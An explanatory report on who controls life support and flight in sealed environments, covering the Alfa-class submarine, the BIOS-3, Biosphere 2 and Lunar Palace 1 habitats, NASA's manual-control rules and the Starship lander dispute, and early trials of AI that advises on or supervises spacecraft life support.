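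Nearly everyone lived and worked in one compartment. A single helmsman steered with two joysticks, and one engineer could control both the reactor and the turbine. Another engineer handled the ballast, watched the empty compartments by camera, and could seal hatches and start damage-control systems remotely. People entered the other compartments mainly for maintenance. Covert Shores' *ALFA Class submarine* argues that the crew would have had better chances in battle because they could leave those compartments sealed. The boat also had an escape chamber that could hold the whole crew, and Soviet engineers tested it with people aboard from the boat's full test depth.

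The reactor was the most troublesome part. Its coolant, a molten mixture of lead and bismuth, made it compact and powerful but solidified if it cooled to about 125 °C. Shutting the reactor down without another source of heat could ruin it, so it had no ordinary safe state. In 1972 the coolant froze in the first boat, K-64, and the navy took the boat out of service. Steam from the shore was supposed to keep the metal liquid in port, but crews usually kept their reactors running instead (Weapons and Warfare, *The Remarkable Alfa*). In another boat, K-123, almost two tonnes of coolant leaked into the reactor compartment, and replacing the reactor took nearly nine years.

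Critics of the small crew focused on maintenance and emergencies at sea. Army Recognition's *Russian Navy Looking at Ways to Reduce the Crew Size* (2016), a TASS news agency report, says that the small crew made maintenance at sea impossible. Spare parts were scarce, and cramped compartments made equipment hard to reach. It adds that a small crew, unlike a large one, cannot fight a fire or a flood while still running the ship. With 31 people in three watches, only about ten would be on duty when trouble started.

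TASS also complains that the automation provided no way to control systems in an emergency. That is too sweeping, because the control room had remote damage controls, the helmsman could put all the steering on one joystick, and small electric motors could move the boat if the main propulsion failed. The criticism is more persuasive if it means that the crew had few ways to run machinery locally after the central controls failed. Hand valves in empty compartments are of little use if the crew can't spare anyone to operate them.

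One of the designers, writing in Military Review's *Small, but very dangerous for the enemy*, calls the automation effective and reliable and says its equipment lasted more than twice as long as planned. The designer blames the submarines' problems on the decision to use an unproven reactor, along with poor bases and inadequate training. The Institute of Control Sciences, which helped develop the automation, also reports that it was reliable in service. Both were judging their own work, but the known accidents partly support them, since the worst ones began in the reactor's cooling system, not the controls.

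None of the seven boats sank. This is reassuring but not decisive, because the class was small, the navy retired it in the 1990s, and the available accounts describe no serious fire or flood at sea that would have tested whether 31 people could save the boat.

Later Russian submarines kept much of the automation but carried more people. TASS reports that the Yasen class could ideally have sailed with a crew of 64 but needed 93, partly because complex equipment requires more skilled people to look after it. The Barents Observer's *Hunter for Red October plans for comeback* quotes a naval source who proposed approaching the Alfa's crew size more gradually. The next boat would be a normal size and use proven equipment, with a crew of 50 to 55 at first and perhaps 30 to 40 later.

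## Sealed habitats on Earth: BIOS-3, Biosphere 2 and Lunar Palace 1

Spacecraft and submarines make and clean their air with machines and stored chemicals. Plants and algae can also do this by taking in carbon dioxide and releasing oxygen, and they feed the crew as well, which makes them attractive for bases on the Moon and Mars. But they need light, can get diseases, and consume oxygen in the dark, while the microbes in soil consume it all the time.

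Three sealed buildings have tested life support in which living things help make the air, with people inside for months at a time. Their crews could leave whenever they chose, so the buildings were safer places than Mir or a submarine to find out who controls the air in such a system.

### BIOS-3

Scientists in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk began in 1965 by connecting a sealed 12-cubic-metre chamber, occupied by one person, to an 18-litre tank of *Chlorella*, a green alga that renewed the occupant's air. Three years later they added a room of wheat and vegetables. The plants then renewed about a quarter of the air and the algae the rest, according to *Bios-3* (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997).

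The team finished BIOS-3 in 1972. It was an underground box of welded stainless steel, with 315 cubic metres divided into four equal compartments. One housed the crew and the control room, two held crops, and the fourth held algae tanks until crops replaced them. According to the Institute of Biophysics' *BIOS-3*, the facility used 400 kW of electricity, much of it for the lamps over the plants.

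The longest run lasted six months, in the winter of 1972–73, with three people inside at any time. Two plant rooms supplied all the oxygen for the first two months, and then the team replaced one with the algae room. Later runs lasted four and five months. According to Salisbury and colleagues, the plants and algae renewed all of the crew's oxygen, though the crew still received dried meat from outside.

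The crew, who had helped to build the system, ran it from day to day. They knew its components and took part in decisions to change the experiment. They could seal off any compartment or join it to any other, which gave them a powerful means of control. Burning plant waste also changed the air, sharply raising carbon dioxide and lowering oxygen. Pumps automatically moved air in and out of two tanks to keep the pressure steady, while technicians outside changed the lamps through the ceiling and a hydroelectric plant 30 km away supplied the electricity.

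Carbon dioxide ranged from about 0.5% to just over 2%, so the crew spent long periods at levels that the Gateway limits would allow for a few hours at most. Their doctors found no lasting harm. The level also stayed fairly steady, and researchers were still working out why half a century after the first run. In *Modeling of Gas Exchange in the BIOS-3 Closed Ecosystem*, Saltykov, Barkhatov and colleagues (2025) point out that wheat and vegetables stop responding to extra carbon dioxide above about 0.15%, so the plants could not have held it at 1 to 2% by absorbing more as it rose. Their computer model reproduces the steady level if either the gas was unevenly spread between compartments or the people breathed out less of it at such concentrations.

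Salisbury and colleagues argue that machines are the weakest part of such a system, because organisms repair themselves. When researchers used ultraviolet light to cut the growth rate of an algal culture by 70%, the culture recovered within a day. But BIOS-3 also had kinds of faults that pumps don't have. When plants weakened, some microbes multiplied more than a thousandfold, enough to threaten the whole system. For the second run, the team added a catalytic converter to clean the air, and the crew stopped washing linen. The converter shed metals and, together with solder, untreated steel and a filter, helped raise the levels of some metals in the plants and their water ten- to twentyfold. The levels remained below those considered harmful, and the team changed the materials before the third run.

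According to the abstract of *Theoretical and experimental decisions in the creation of an artificial ecosystem*, a paper on the same line of research, people have to control small ecosystems deliberately because the chance processes that stabilise natural ecosystems cannot stabilise small ones.

### Biosphere 2 and the missing oxygen

The designers of Biosphere 2 relied much more on nature. They expected a large and varied ecosystem to organise itself, so they put about 3,000 species into a 1.28-hectare greenhouse near Oracle, Arizona, with a rainforest, savannah, desert, marsh, small ocean and farm. *Using a Closed Ecological System to Study Earth's Biosphere* (Nelson, Burgess and colleagues, 1993) describes a computer network that collected readings from about 1,900 points. An energy plant outside supplied electricity and hot and cold water. Eight people entered on 26 September 1991 and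 stayed for two years.

The crew expected trouble with carbon dioxide and had several ways to manage it. The level averaged 1,060 parts per million (0.106%) in June 1992 but 2,466 the previous December, when there was less light. That winter they watered the desert early to start its plants growing, cut back the savannah grass to make it regrow, stored the cuttings dry and stopped most composting. They also used a chemical scrubber designed by a crew member, Taber MacCallum, who described it in *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions* (1993), a message posted from inside. The scrubber removed 100 to 200 parts per million a day, but a dull day could add 300 to 400, so on such days it could only slow the rise.

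The oxygen level fell unexpectedly, from 20.9% to 18% in four months. From the spring of 1992 it fell by about 0.25 percentage points a month, reaching about 14.4% by mid-January 1993. At the site's altitude, that gave an oxygen pressure of roughly 95 mmHg, the same as at about 4,100 metres. The oxygen pressure had dropped below Gateway's minimum of 127 mmHg within the first four months.

Some of them became tired and developed sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Hunger may explain part of the tiredness, since they ate only 2,000 to 2,200 kilocalories a day. People who move to high altitude usually make more red blood cells. *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System* (Nelson, Dempster and colleagues, 1994) reports that medical examinations had found no such increase by September 1992, after almost a year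 of gradually falling oxygen.

A leak could not have caused the oxygen loss, because incoming air would have brought in oxygen. Engineers confirmed that the building exchanged less than 10% of its air with the outside each year. Dempster (1993), in *Biosphere 2*, took this as evidence that the cause was inside. The *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* lists a slow leak as a contributing factor, but Dempster (2008), in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*, calculated that a leak of just 1% a day would have hidden the decline by letting in fresh air.

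Soil microbes were an obvious suspect, but the carbon dioxide readings did not fit. When microbes break down plant matter, they produce about one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they use:

CH₂O + O₂ → CO₂ + H₂O

A loss of 6.5 percentage points of oxygen should therefore have added about 6.5 points of carbon dioxide. In January 1993 the air contained 0.35% carbon dioxide, and the scrubber's output accounted for a fifth of the missing oxygen. MacCallum wrote that about 12,000 kg had disappeared and that only the soil seemed big enough to hold it. One theory was that iron or other minerals in the soil were absorbing oxygen directly, and another was that microbes were turning it into carbon dioxide, which then formed calcium carbonate in the soil.

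The second theory was close, but most of the carbon dioxide had gone into the building. Jeff Severinghaus and Wallace Broecker of Columbia University traced it through its isotopes, which are forms of an element that differ slightly in mass. The gas had reacted with calcium hydroxide in the exposed concrete:

Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

Soil microbes in Biosphere 2 had been using oxygen faster than the plants could replace it, and the concrete had absorbed much of the carbon dioxide that the plants needed to make oxygen. The soil was rich in organic matter, which held about 540,000 kg of carbon. Breaking down less than 1% of this organic matter would use 12,000 kg of oxygen, and breaking down about 3% would use all the oxygen in the building.

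The concrete hid the cause, but it probably also protected the crew. MacCallum thought health problems began at around 1% carbon dioxide. Without the concrete, carbon dioxide would probably have passed that level within months, and the crew would have faced a more urgent problem that was easier to diagnose.

### Why no switch or valve could have fixed it

The crew could adjust a great deal, but nothing they had inside could replace 12 tonnes of oxygen.

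The Biosphere 2 crew could not stop the microbes in the soil. Cooling or drying the soil would have slowed them, but it would also have slowed the crops that supplied the crew's food and some of their oxygen. The BIOS-3 crew could have sealed off a failing plant room, but Biosphere 2's farm and wild areas shared the same air.

They also could not make the plants photosynthesize much faster. BIOS-3 had lamps, but Biosphere 2 depended on sunlight, and its glass and frame let in only 40 to 50% of it.

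The scrubber stored carbon dioxide as limestone, which a furnace was meant to heat to 950 °C in summer to release the gas for the plants to turn back into oxygen. The furnace failed, but even if it had worked perfectly, the limestone from the first winter could have returned only about 0.9 percentage points of oxygen.

A machine that split carbon dioxide would have helped even less. Converting all the carbon dioxide in Biosphere 2's air in January 1993 would have raised oxygen by at most 0.35 percentage points, about as much as the habitat lost in six weeks, and left the plants without the carbon dioxide they needed to grow.

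Electrolysis, the usual way to make oxygen on submarines, could have worked. Making 12,000 kg of oxygen takes about 13.5 tonnes of water, and the building held more than 4,000 tonnes. But the designers had not foreseen an oxygen shortage and had not installed an electrolyser large enough to correct one. The crew also did not know what was causing the shortage.

On medical advice, the project began injecting pure oxygen from outside in January 1993, raising the level to 19% over several weeks. It added more in August. Judging from MacCallum's figures, the first injection was about 8 tonnes, enough for eight people to breathe for more than three years. The injections worked even though nobody yet knew why the oxygen had fallen. Stored oxygen, like a pressure suit during a leak, can keep people alive before anyone has found the fault.

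Even at the slower rate of 1992, Biosphere 2 was losing about 15 kg of oxygen a day, more than twice what its crew breathed. That much oxygen would be hard to replace at a distant base, and no reasonable stock of oxygen candles could have done it. Candles could have supplied the eight people only in a small shelter sealed off from the soil, with its own scrubber.

Workers sealed the concrete before the second crew entered in March 1994, and that six-month run needed no extra oxygen. This supports the diagnosis, although the soil had also had more time to settle. The shorter run is unlikely to explain the difference, because the oxygen level had fallen by almost three percentage points in four months with the first crew.

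### The open doors of 1994

People outside Biosphere 2 controlled its power, cooling and communications, so a dispute among them could affect the crew. During the first run, the chief executive, Margaret Augustine, dismissed crew member Jane Poynter and ordered her out for telling the project's publicist that the crew were eating seed stocks grown outside. By Poynter's account, she stayed because nobody could remove her without ending the experiment.

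On 1 April 1994, less than a month into the second run, the project's financial backer, Ed Bass, took over the site. Federal marshals enforced a restraining order against the managers, and Bass put Steve Bannon, then an investment banker, in charge. The two sides disagreed over money, publicity and the quality of the research. Abigail Alling, who had been in the first crew, said that the new team changed the locks and telephone codes and cut the former managers off from safety data. She thought the new team did not understand the system that kept the seven people inside alive.

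At three in the morning on 5 April, Alling and another former crew member, Mark Van Thillo, opened an airlock and three emergency exits from outside. The doors stayed open for about 15 minutes, and five panes of glass were broken. The building exchanged about a tenth of its air with the outside, as much as would normally leak in a year or more. Alling denied that this was sabotage. She considered the building in a state of emergency and said the crew deserved to choose between leaving and continuing under the new management.

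It is doubtful that there was an emergency, since the second run continued for another five months and there is no sign that the crew's air was failing that night. But Alling's complaint about access to data was reasonable in principle, because experienced operators cannot judge whether a crew is safe without seeing the readings. Bass's team presumably had good reasons to keep former managers away from the controls during a legal dispute. The handover would have been safer if people who knew the system had kept monitoring it.

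The Biosphere 2 crew had little say in either the takeover or the opening of the doors. The outside air spoiled the measurements but didn't harm the crew, whereas opening the doors of a habitat on the Moon would have killed them.

### Lunar Palace 1

Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing, was closer in size to BIOS-3. Its 500 cubic metres held a living cabin, two plant cabins with 35 kinds of plants, and mealworms that supplied some of the protein. In 2017 and 2018, two groups of four volunteers took turns living there for a total of 370 days. Oxygen stayed between 20.1% and 21.5%, and carbon dioxide averaged about 1,240 parts per million and never exceeded 4,131.

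Sensors recorded both gases continuously. To correct the balance, the team changed the plants' daily hours of light and the rate at which a fermenter broke down solid waste. Slowing the fermenter made a noticeable difference because it released about 670 grams of carbon dioxide a day, two-thirds as much as a person. Beihang University calls this approach "biological modulation" and credits it with keeping the system steady through crew changes, power cuts and equipment trouble. The researchers also described the system as self-correcting. Some of the stability may have come from the plants, but people chose the measures and seem to have made the adjustments too. Automatic control apparently dealt more with routine conditions such as lighting and temperature than with decisions about the gas balance.

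Those decisions mattered after the first crew change, when the second group breathed out about 10% more carbon dioxide than the first and the level rose for weeks. The researchers found that carbon dioxide above about 3,000 parts per million slowed the plants' growth, which made the gas build up further. Later they deliberately held back the wheat, and carbon dioxide climbed again. Both times, the level fell after they adjusted the plants' light and the fermenter.

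The final phase was also meant to include "various sudden failures", according to Beihang University. In the last month the team cut the power for two, three and four hours. Carbon dioxide rose by 251 to 312 parts per million an hour but stayed below 1,800, and it returned to a stable level within 12 to 24 hours. There may also have been unplanned cuts. ZME Science (2018) reported that the lab had "unexpected blackouts", which the chief designer, Liu Hong, said had challenged both the system and the volunteers.

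At the rates measured, carbon dioxide would have taken about two and a half to three days to reach 2%. Four people alone would raise it by about 183 parts per million an hour in 500 cubic metres. Equipment took up some of that space, and people produce more of the gas when active, but plants, animals and microbes probably accounted for much of the difference from the measured rates. A scrubber that loses power stops removing carbon dioxide, but plants in the dark also start adding it. A crew that relies on plants therefore needs another way to remove carbon dioxide during a long power cut, or a way to seal itself off from the plants.

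### Time to act without knowing what to do

The crew of Soyuz 11 ran out of time to close a valve. Oxygen in Biosphere 2 fell for more than a year, but its crew had no comparable manual fix. Most of the serious biological faults in these habitats also developed slowly, and people often understood them only afterwards.

Two attempts to grow wheat on Mir show how this differs from an ordinary breakdown. Salisbury and colleagues report that four of six sets of lamps failed in 1995, so the wheat grew poorly. In 1996 the lamps worked and the plants grew vigorously, with many heads. The researchers found only after the harvest reached Earth that every head was sterile, apparently because of ethylene, a plant hormone, in the cabin air. A crew relying on that wheat for food would have seen a healthy crop until they looked for grain.

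| Fault | How it developed | Cause known at the time? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts in Lunar Palace 1 | Over hours | Yes | Restore the power |
| Winter carbon dioxide in Biosphere 2 | Over weeks | Yes | Scrubber, pruning, watering, less composting |
| Metals in BIOS-3 | Over a four-month run | Not until analysis | New materials for the next run |
| Oxygen loss in Biosphere 2 | Over 16 months | No | Oxygen from outside |
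| Sterile wheat on Mir | Over one crop | No | None possible by the time of discovery |

More time is still valuable. It let Biosphere 2's crew take measurements, consult outside specialists and wait for a delivery of oxygen. But it helps only if people notice the trend, have some way to respond and agree on when to stop waiting. The readings clearly showed oxygen falling from the first months, yet the project did not add any until some of the crew were ill.

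The crews of all three habitats could have walked out at any point. BIOS-3 had a door to the outside in every compartment, and its designers expected people to be out within 20 seconds. Nobody ever needed to use one in an emergency. Because Biosphere 2's crew could leave, it was reasonable to let the oxygen there fall further than a space agency would have allowed. But an exit protects people only if they are willing to use it, and being free to leave also made leaving, or even accepting oxygen from outside, look like failure. Critics attacked the oxygen injection, and the ecologist H. T. Odum complained that journalists were treating the project like an Olympic contest.

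## NASA's manual control rule and the Starship lunar lander

Unlike the crew of Biosphere 2, people on the Moon cannot escape a failing craft by walking out. They depend on their lander to bring them down, keep them alive on the surface and carry them back to lunar orbit. NASA requires the lander to give the crew some manual control. In 2026, NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether SpaceX's lander, a version of its Starship rocket, meets that requirement.

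### What the rules require

NASA certifies a spacecraft as "human-rated" before it carries people. Bayt's HEOMD-003 Revision B sets requirements for vehicles that take crews beyond low Earth orbit, including lunar landers. The Orion capsule and its rocket come under older rules, which NASA (2023) moved unchanged into a technical standard, NASA-STD-8719.29. The two documents share much of their wording.

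The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the craft wherever this is necessary for the mission, or would prevent a catastrophe or a forced early return. A catastrophe here means a death or permanent disability, or the unplanned loss of a major part of the craft that could cause either. The rule does not require a separate control for every part. For instance, nobody could individually work the valves that meter propellant into an engine, but a throttle that moves them all together gives the crew the same control over the result.

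The crew must also be able to override high-level automation, such as an automatic abort or a change of operating mode, as long as the handover is safe. They must be able to steer and point the craft by hand. The functions that keep the crew alive must work without help from Earth, and so must a lander's ability to abandon its descent and rejoin another spacecraft.

Other rules require the craft to survive at least one accidental action by anyone controlling it, in space or on the ground, even when something else has already failed. They are meant to keep a mistake like the unplugged cable on Mir from causing a catastrophe.

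NASA also requires automation where people would be too slow. Under the 2023 standard, a crewed spacecraft must start an abort automatically if it detects that its launch rocket is about to fail catastrophically. The crew and ground controllers must also be able to start one, because they may know something the sensors missed.

### What counts as manual control

Spacecraft software usually separates guidance from flight control. Guidance works out a path to the target, and flight control fires the engines and thrusters to follow it. A crew can intervene at several points in this process, but only some of these interventions satisfy NASA's rule on steering.

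| What the crew can do | Does it count as manual control of the flight path? |
|---|---|
| Choose among landing sites or paths that the guidance software offers | No |
| Cancel an automatic abort | No, though it is an override |
| Bypass guidance and steer through the normal flight control system | Yes, this is the minimum |
| Steer through an independent flight control system | Yes, this is the most robust version |

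Choosing from a list does not count as manual control because the crew can go only where the software has already calculated that the lander can go. If the software has the wrong position for the lander, or classifies a field of boulders as flat ground, every choice on the list may contain the same error. A pilot who sees a safe place that is not on the list has no way to reach it. NASA therefore requires, at minimum, that the crew be able to fly any path the flight control system can fly.

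That minimum still allows a design in which the pilot bypasses guidance but steers through the normal flight control system. The pilot could then correct a bad choice of landing site, but might be unable to steer if the flight control computers crashed. Only a manual system independent of those computers covers both failures. Gordon Cooper had something like this on Faith 7, where the manual modes kept working after the automatic system lost power.

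A pilot also needs to know what the craft is doing. Bayt notes that manual control is neither safe nor accurate without displays, instruments, video or windows, and expects engineers to check these in a cockpit. The craft must also handle well on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how hard an aircraft is to fly. It needs one of the three best ratings with everything working, but a somewhat worse rating may be acceptable after a failure or for an unusually difficult task. The controls that Vasily Tsibliev used on Mir, without measurements of distance or speed, would have fallen well short of these standards.

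The steering rule's wording changed slightly between the two documents. The 2023 standard has an exception for the early part of a launch, when the rocket must follow such a narrow path through the atmosphere that a pilot could only do what the guidance system was already doing. HEOMD-003 has no exception in the rule itself but gives the same reasoning in a note. The notes in both documents also exempt craft under parachutes, which nobody can steer. None of this covers a Moon landing, where the engines control the craft all the way down.

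### When every copy of the software fails

HEOMD-003 goes further than the 2023 standard on software common-mode failure. Bayt accepts that careful development and testing cannot rule out such failures, and allows a programme three ways to deal with them.

NASA prefers an alternative that can do the whole job, perhaps with different software, and treats this as equivalent to a working backup for a broken machine. A programme may instead plan to restart or repair the software, if analysis shows that the crew would have time to do so before anyone came to harm. It may also accept the risk if an alternative would be unreasonable or if the failure would leave no time to respond. It must then explain how it will keep the failure unlikely and how the software could recover from any faulty state.

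The same software failure can therefore call for different answers in different parts of a craft. A scrubber can stop for hours without killing anyone, and the cosmonauts who revived the space station's computers in 2007 had days. A landing allows much less time. If a software failure shut down the engines of a lander hovering at height h above the Moon, it would reach the ground after

t = √(2h ÷ g)

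where g is the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared. From 1 km it would fall for 35 seconds, and from 100 metres for 11 seconds, hitting the ground at about 65 km/h. A restart would have to finish early enough for the engines to stop the fall. Near the ground, designers are left with a separate system that is ready to take over at once, or with accepting the risk.

The separate system can be a simpler way of flying rather than a pilot. When a Soyuz capsule loses its main attitude control during re-entry, it can fall back on a ballistic entry, a simpler and steeper descent that NASA gives as an example of dissimilar redundancy. A Soyuz bringing home the station's sixth crew had to use it and landed short of its target. The crew waited in what NASA calls a survival situation because rescuers had no accurate position for them. Engineers then added a locating system, which worked when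 the fifteenth crew also came down ballistically. That crew included Yurchikhin and Kotov, who had repaired the station's computers a few months earlier.

Emergency equipment does not count towards failure tolerance, the number of failures a craft can suffer and still do its job. The rules exclude fire extinguishers, breathing masks, launch and entry suits, and escape systems used only during launch. A mask, for example, may save someone after the air has turned bad, but it doesn't prevent the air from turning bad. Going home early in a spacecraft that is working normally does count, because the crew leaves before the catastrophe.

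The rule is demanding because some of this equipment is very effective. Pressure suits would have saved the crew of Soyuz 11, but a designer could not use them to justify a valve with no backup. The 2023 standard is not quite consistent about this, since it excludes entry suits from failure tolerance but also lists them as an example of dissimilar redundancy against a loss of cabin pressure. HEOMD-003 leaves that example out.

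Lithium hydroxide canisters are harder to classify because their role depends as much on the crew's procedures as on the canisters themselves. They could reasonably count as a backup if the crew starts using them in place of the scrubber while the air is still healthy, but they look more like emergency equipment if the crew saves them for use after carbon dioxide has become dangerous.

### The disagreement with SpaceX

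NASA's Artemis programme is meant to return people to the Moon, and the agency has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to build landers. SpaceX's is 52 metres tall, with the cabin at the top, while Blue Origin's Blue Moon is about 16 metres tall. NASA's Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency, examined both contracts in March 2026. The summary of its report, *NASA’s Management of the Human Landing System Contracts*, credits NASA with controlling costs but warns that the agency could not rescue a crew stranded in space or on the Moon.

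The auditors found that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether the lander met the intent of the manual control rule. According to excerpts published by ArcaMax, the auditors regarded manual control as essential to the crew's survival as well as to certification. NASA was tracking the question as a growing risk, despite assurances from SpaceX. The Space Review's *The Mars Tax* describes the dispute as being about whether Starship gives its crew enough manual options. By NASA's definition, however, the number of options matters less than whether any of them lets a pilot bypass the guidance software.

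SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes the auditors' warning about the critical design review, at which engineers approve a detailed design. If NASA and SpaceX had not agreed on a solution by then, automation might become the only way to land, or SpaceX might have to make large, late changes. The auditors thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask NASA to waive the rule.

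NASA previously granted SpaceX a waiver from the manual control requirement for Crew Dragon, the company's capsule for flights to the space station. The auditors pointed out that SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before it carried people, and that Starship would have no such record as a lunar lander. They recommended that NASA review the Dragon waiver for lessons and update its analyses of how a lander's crew could survive an emergency. NASA agreed to both.

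The dispute was still open in May 2026, according to NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon*. In March, key decisions about Blue Origin's manual controls were also still to come.

NASA has since kept its choice of lander open. In the 2026 presentation *NASA'S Human Landing System*, Creech, the lander programme's manager, lists a test of Orion with both landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and a first landing in early 2028, with a lander still to be chosen. In October, CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that NASA would wait until testing showed which lander was the obvious choice. NASA could learn something about each company's controls from the 2027 flight. It expects Blue Origin's test craft to carry all the major flight software and control systems of the company's crewed lander.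 But docking in Earth orbit is a different task from landing, and the designs may be expensive to change by the time of the test.

### The case for automation

SpaceX has said little in public about why it thinks its design is good enough. Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026) notes that NASA and both companies had largely been silent about the landers. Space.com's *SpaceX looking into 'simplified' Starship Artemis 3 mission* reports that in October 2025 SpaceX said it was assessing a simpler mission that would reach the Moon sooner while "simultaneously improving crew safety". That statement is about the whole mission and does not explain who should land the craft.

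SpaceX's record still supports a reasonable case for automation. ArcaMax reports that Crew Dragon has made all its dockings with the station automatically. On 14 November 2026, after 14 orbits, a Starship upper stage flew itself back to its launch tower and between two mechanical arms, which caught it (Greenwood, 2026, *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*). Few pilots could steer a craft that size so precisely.

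Starship may also be hard to land by hand because the cabin is near the top of a 52-metre craft, so a pilot would probably depend on cameras and instruments to judge the ground below. Software could use the same measurements and react faster, and manual controls would be of little use if the cameras and instruments failed. Manual controls also give the crew new ways to make a mistake, as the collision with Mir showed.

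These are good reasons to land automatically as a rule, but weaker reasons to give the crew no other way to land. Dragon is an imperfect comparison because a capsule approaching the station can usually stop or back away while people work out what is wrong. A lander hovering over the Moon has no such safe state, because it uses propellant every second and has to land or climb back to orbit before it runs short.

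The tower catch took place at a site SpaceX had built for it, but the lander will come down on rough ground near the Moon's south pole, where the auditors feared that such a tall craft could tip over. On the November flight, the SpaceX booster's engines stopped too soon on the way back. Its guidance system detected that it was in the wrong position for a catch and sent it towards the sea. This protected the tower but lost the booster, which was sensible with nobody aboard.

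SpaceX must also first land a Starship on the Moon without a crew. A success would be encouraging, but a system that fails one landing in three would still have a two-in-three chance of passing a single test.

### What Apollo and Artemis II add

The auditors' best historical argument is that crews used manual control on all six Apollo landings. On Apollo 11, the automatic system was taking the lander towards a crater surrounded by boulders, so Neil Armstrong flew on to smoother ground. A computer would have had to detect the boulders to do this, and a list of landing sites chosen before the flight might not have helped.

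But every Apollo commander took over from the computer, so the six landings don't show whether automatic ones would have failed. Modern landers can also carry sensors that detect boulders and slopes, which would remove some of the need for a pilot's eyes. Flying by hand also carried its own risk, since Armstrong's search for a better landing spot left less than a minute's worth of descent propellant.

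Apollo's pilots also had help from a computer, which worked the thrusters and throttle while they tilted the lander with a hand controller and adjusted its rate of descent with a switch. This resembles NASA's current minimum requirement, under which the pilot takes over guidance but not flight control. Apollo is therefore good evidence for letting a crew choose where to land at the last moment, but it doesn't show that a crew could land after all the flight computers had failed.

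The astronauts on Artemis II, who flew around the Moon in 2026, tested manual piloting in Orion, using the rocket's discarded upper stage as a target. Such a test can show whether a craft responds well and whether its displays are clear enough, as NASA's rules require. It is much weaker evidence about landing, because the crew had a working spacecraft, had prepared for the exercise and were not descending toward the surface.

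Boeing's Starliner offers a closer example of manual control during a real fault. On its first crewed flight, in 2024, several thrusters failed as it approached the space station, and the astronauts used manual control to help deal with the problem. NASA later brought the capsule home empty, and it landed automatically without trouble.

Pilots also need practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 2025 that delays to Starship might leave astronauts too little time or too few facilities to train on its controls, which could make the loss of a crew during landing more likely, according to The Space Review. The Spokesman-Review reported that SpaceX has since been building a cabin on the ground with working avionics and life support, which the company says will give crews realistic training. Creech also lists tests with crews at the controls.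 But astronauts cannot train properly on manual controls until SpaceX has decided what those controls are, which is another reason to settle the dispute early.

On balance, NASA has the stronger argument for the first landings. Starship has never landed on the Moon, the crew would have little time to respond to a fault, and nobody could rescue them. Manual control would not help with every failure, but it would help when the software is working but has misjudged the situation, which automation handles badly. A waiver would be easier to defend after a series of successful automatic landings, or if SpaceX could show that a separate guidance system would catch the mistakes a pilot would catch. It would be hard to defend if the main reason were that the design review had already taken place.

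### Steering does not supply air

The dispute is about flying the lander. If the scrubber failed, manual steering might get the crew back to Orion sooner, but it would not clean the air, as on Faith 7. The crew would need stored chemicals, spare parts or a second machine to do that.

NASA's general rule on crew control covers life support wherever crew intervention would prevent a catastrophe, but it lets each programme decide how much the crew should be able to operate.

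A chemical fallback would add very little mass to Starship. Two people would need about 15 kg of lithium hydroxide and 26 kg of sodium chlorate for a week, not counting the canisters. That is about 0.04% of Starship's payload capacity, which The Space Review gives as 100 tonnes. Weight would therefore be a weak reason to leave the canisters out, though they would still need storage, testing and a way to move air through them.

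Testing is a bigger concern because NASA does not require either company to include life support or airlocks on its uncrewed landing, SpacePolicyOnline reports. The equipment may therefore first be exposed to lunar dust when people are depending on it. During Apollo, dust clogged filters and stuck to seals. NASA officials told the auditors that they had weighed risk, cost and schedule before leaving life support out. Engineers can find many faults using SpaceX's cabin on the ground, but it is a poor substitute for testing on the lunar surface.

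The uncrewed Starship can also fly without the elevator that will carry astronauts the 35 metres between the cabin and the ground. As of March 2026, the design gave the crew no other way back into the lander if the elevator failed. SpaceX was trying to make the elevator robust, and NASA was tracking it as a top risk. Even after a perfect manual landing, and with the lander's air supply working normally, astronauts stuck at the bottom would have only the oxygen in their suits.

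## AI in control of life support: trials and simulations

A crew on the Moon can get a reply from engineers on Earth within seconds. Near Mars, a reply could take up to 44 minutes (Manikkan, Rhee and colleagues, 2026, *Bayesian thermal digital twin for a space habitat*). NASA and several universities are therefore testing AI that could find and handle life-support faults on board. So far it has mostly advised people in mock habitats or run simulated habitats with nobody inside.

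### Advice, supervised control and sole control

An AI that only advises can suggest what has gone wrong and which procedure to follow, but people carry it out. Under supervised control, the AI operates the equipment while people watch and can overrule it. Under sole control, nobody could step in soon enough to change the outcome.

| Role of the AI | Who acts on a fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | People, using the AI's suggestions | Software that helped station crews manage a water analyser |
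| Supervised control | The AI, while people watch | Software that powers up an experiment rack on the station |
| Sole control | The AI alone | An empty habitat out of contact with Earth |

*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) uses a finer scale for satellites, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the software plans a response to a fault but waits for a person to start it. At level 3 it responds without approval, and by level 5 people check on it only occasionally. The scale measures how much the software does but not whether anyone could take over from it, which matters more to a crew. At level 0, a satellite's only automatic response to trouble is to enter a safe mode while people on the ground work out what to do, but an occupied habitat has no such safe state.

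AI has been tested on the International Space Station in tasks peripheral to life support, but none of the trials described here put it in charge of the crew's air. *Artificial Intelligence* (Frank, 2019), a review of NASA's work, describes a seven-month trial in which astronauts used software that planned tasks and diagnosed faults to manage a water-quality analyser and some laptops. The software could detect 70 faults in the analyser, which it and the crew together managed successfully 88% of the time. In another trial, a single action by an astronaut set off 59 commands that powered up an experiment rack, a job that normally involved three flight controllers. Stanford University (2025) reported a successful test on the station of a system that helps robots plan their movements.

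### Why distance matters

About 70 flight controllers across three daily shifts support the station's crew, along with more than 30 engineers in a separate support room, according to *From Space to Street*, a NASA presentation (Vera, 2025). They watch the station's data, guide the crew through repairs and work out what a fault might do next. The station has averaged 1.7 incidents a year that needed urgent diagnosis.

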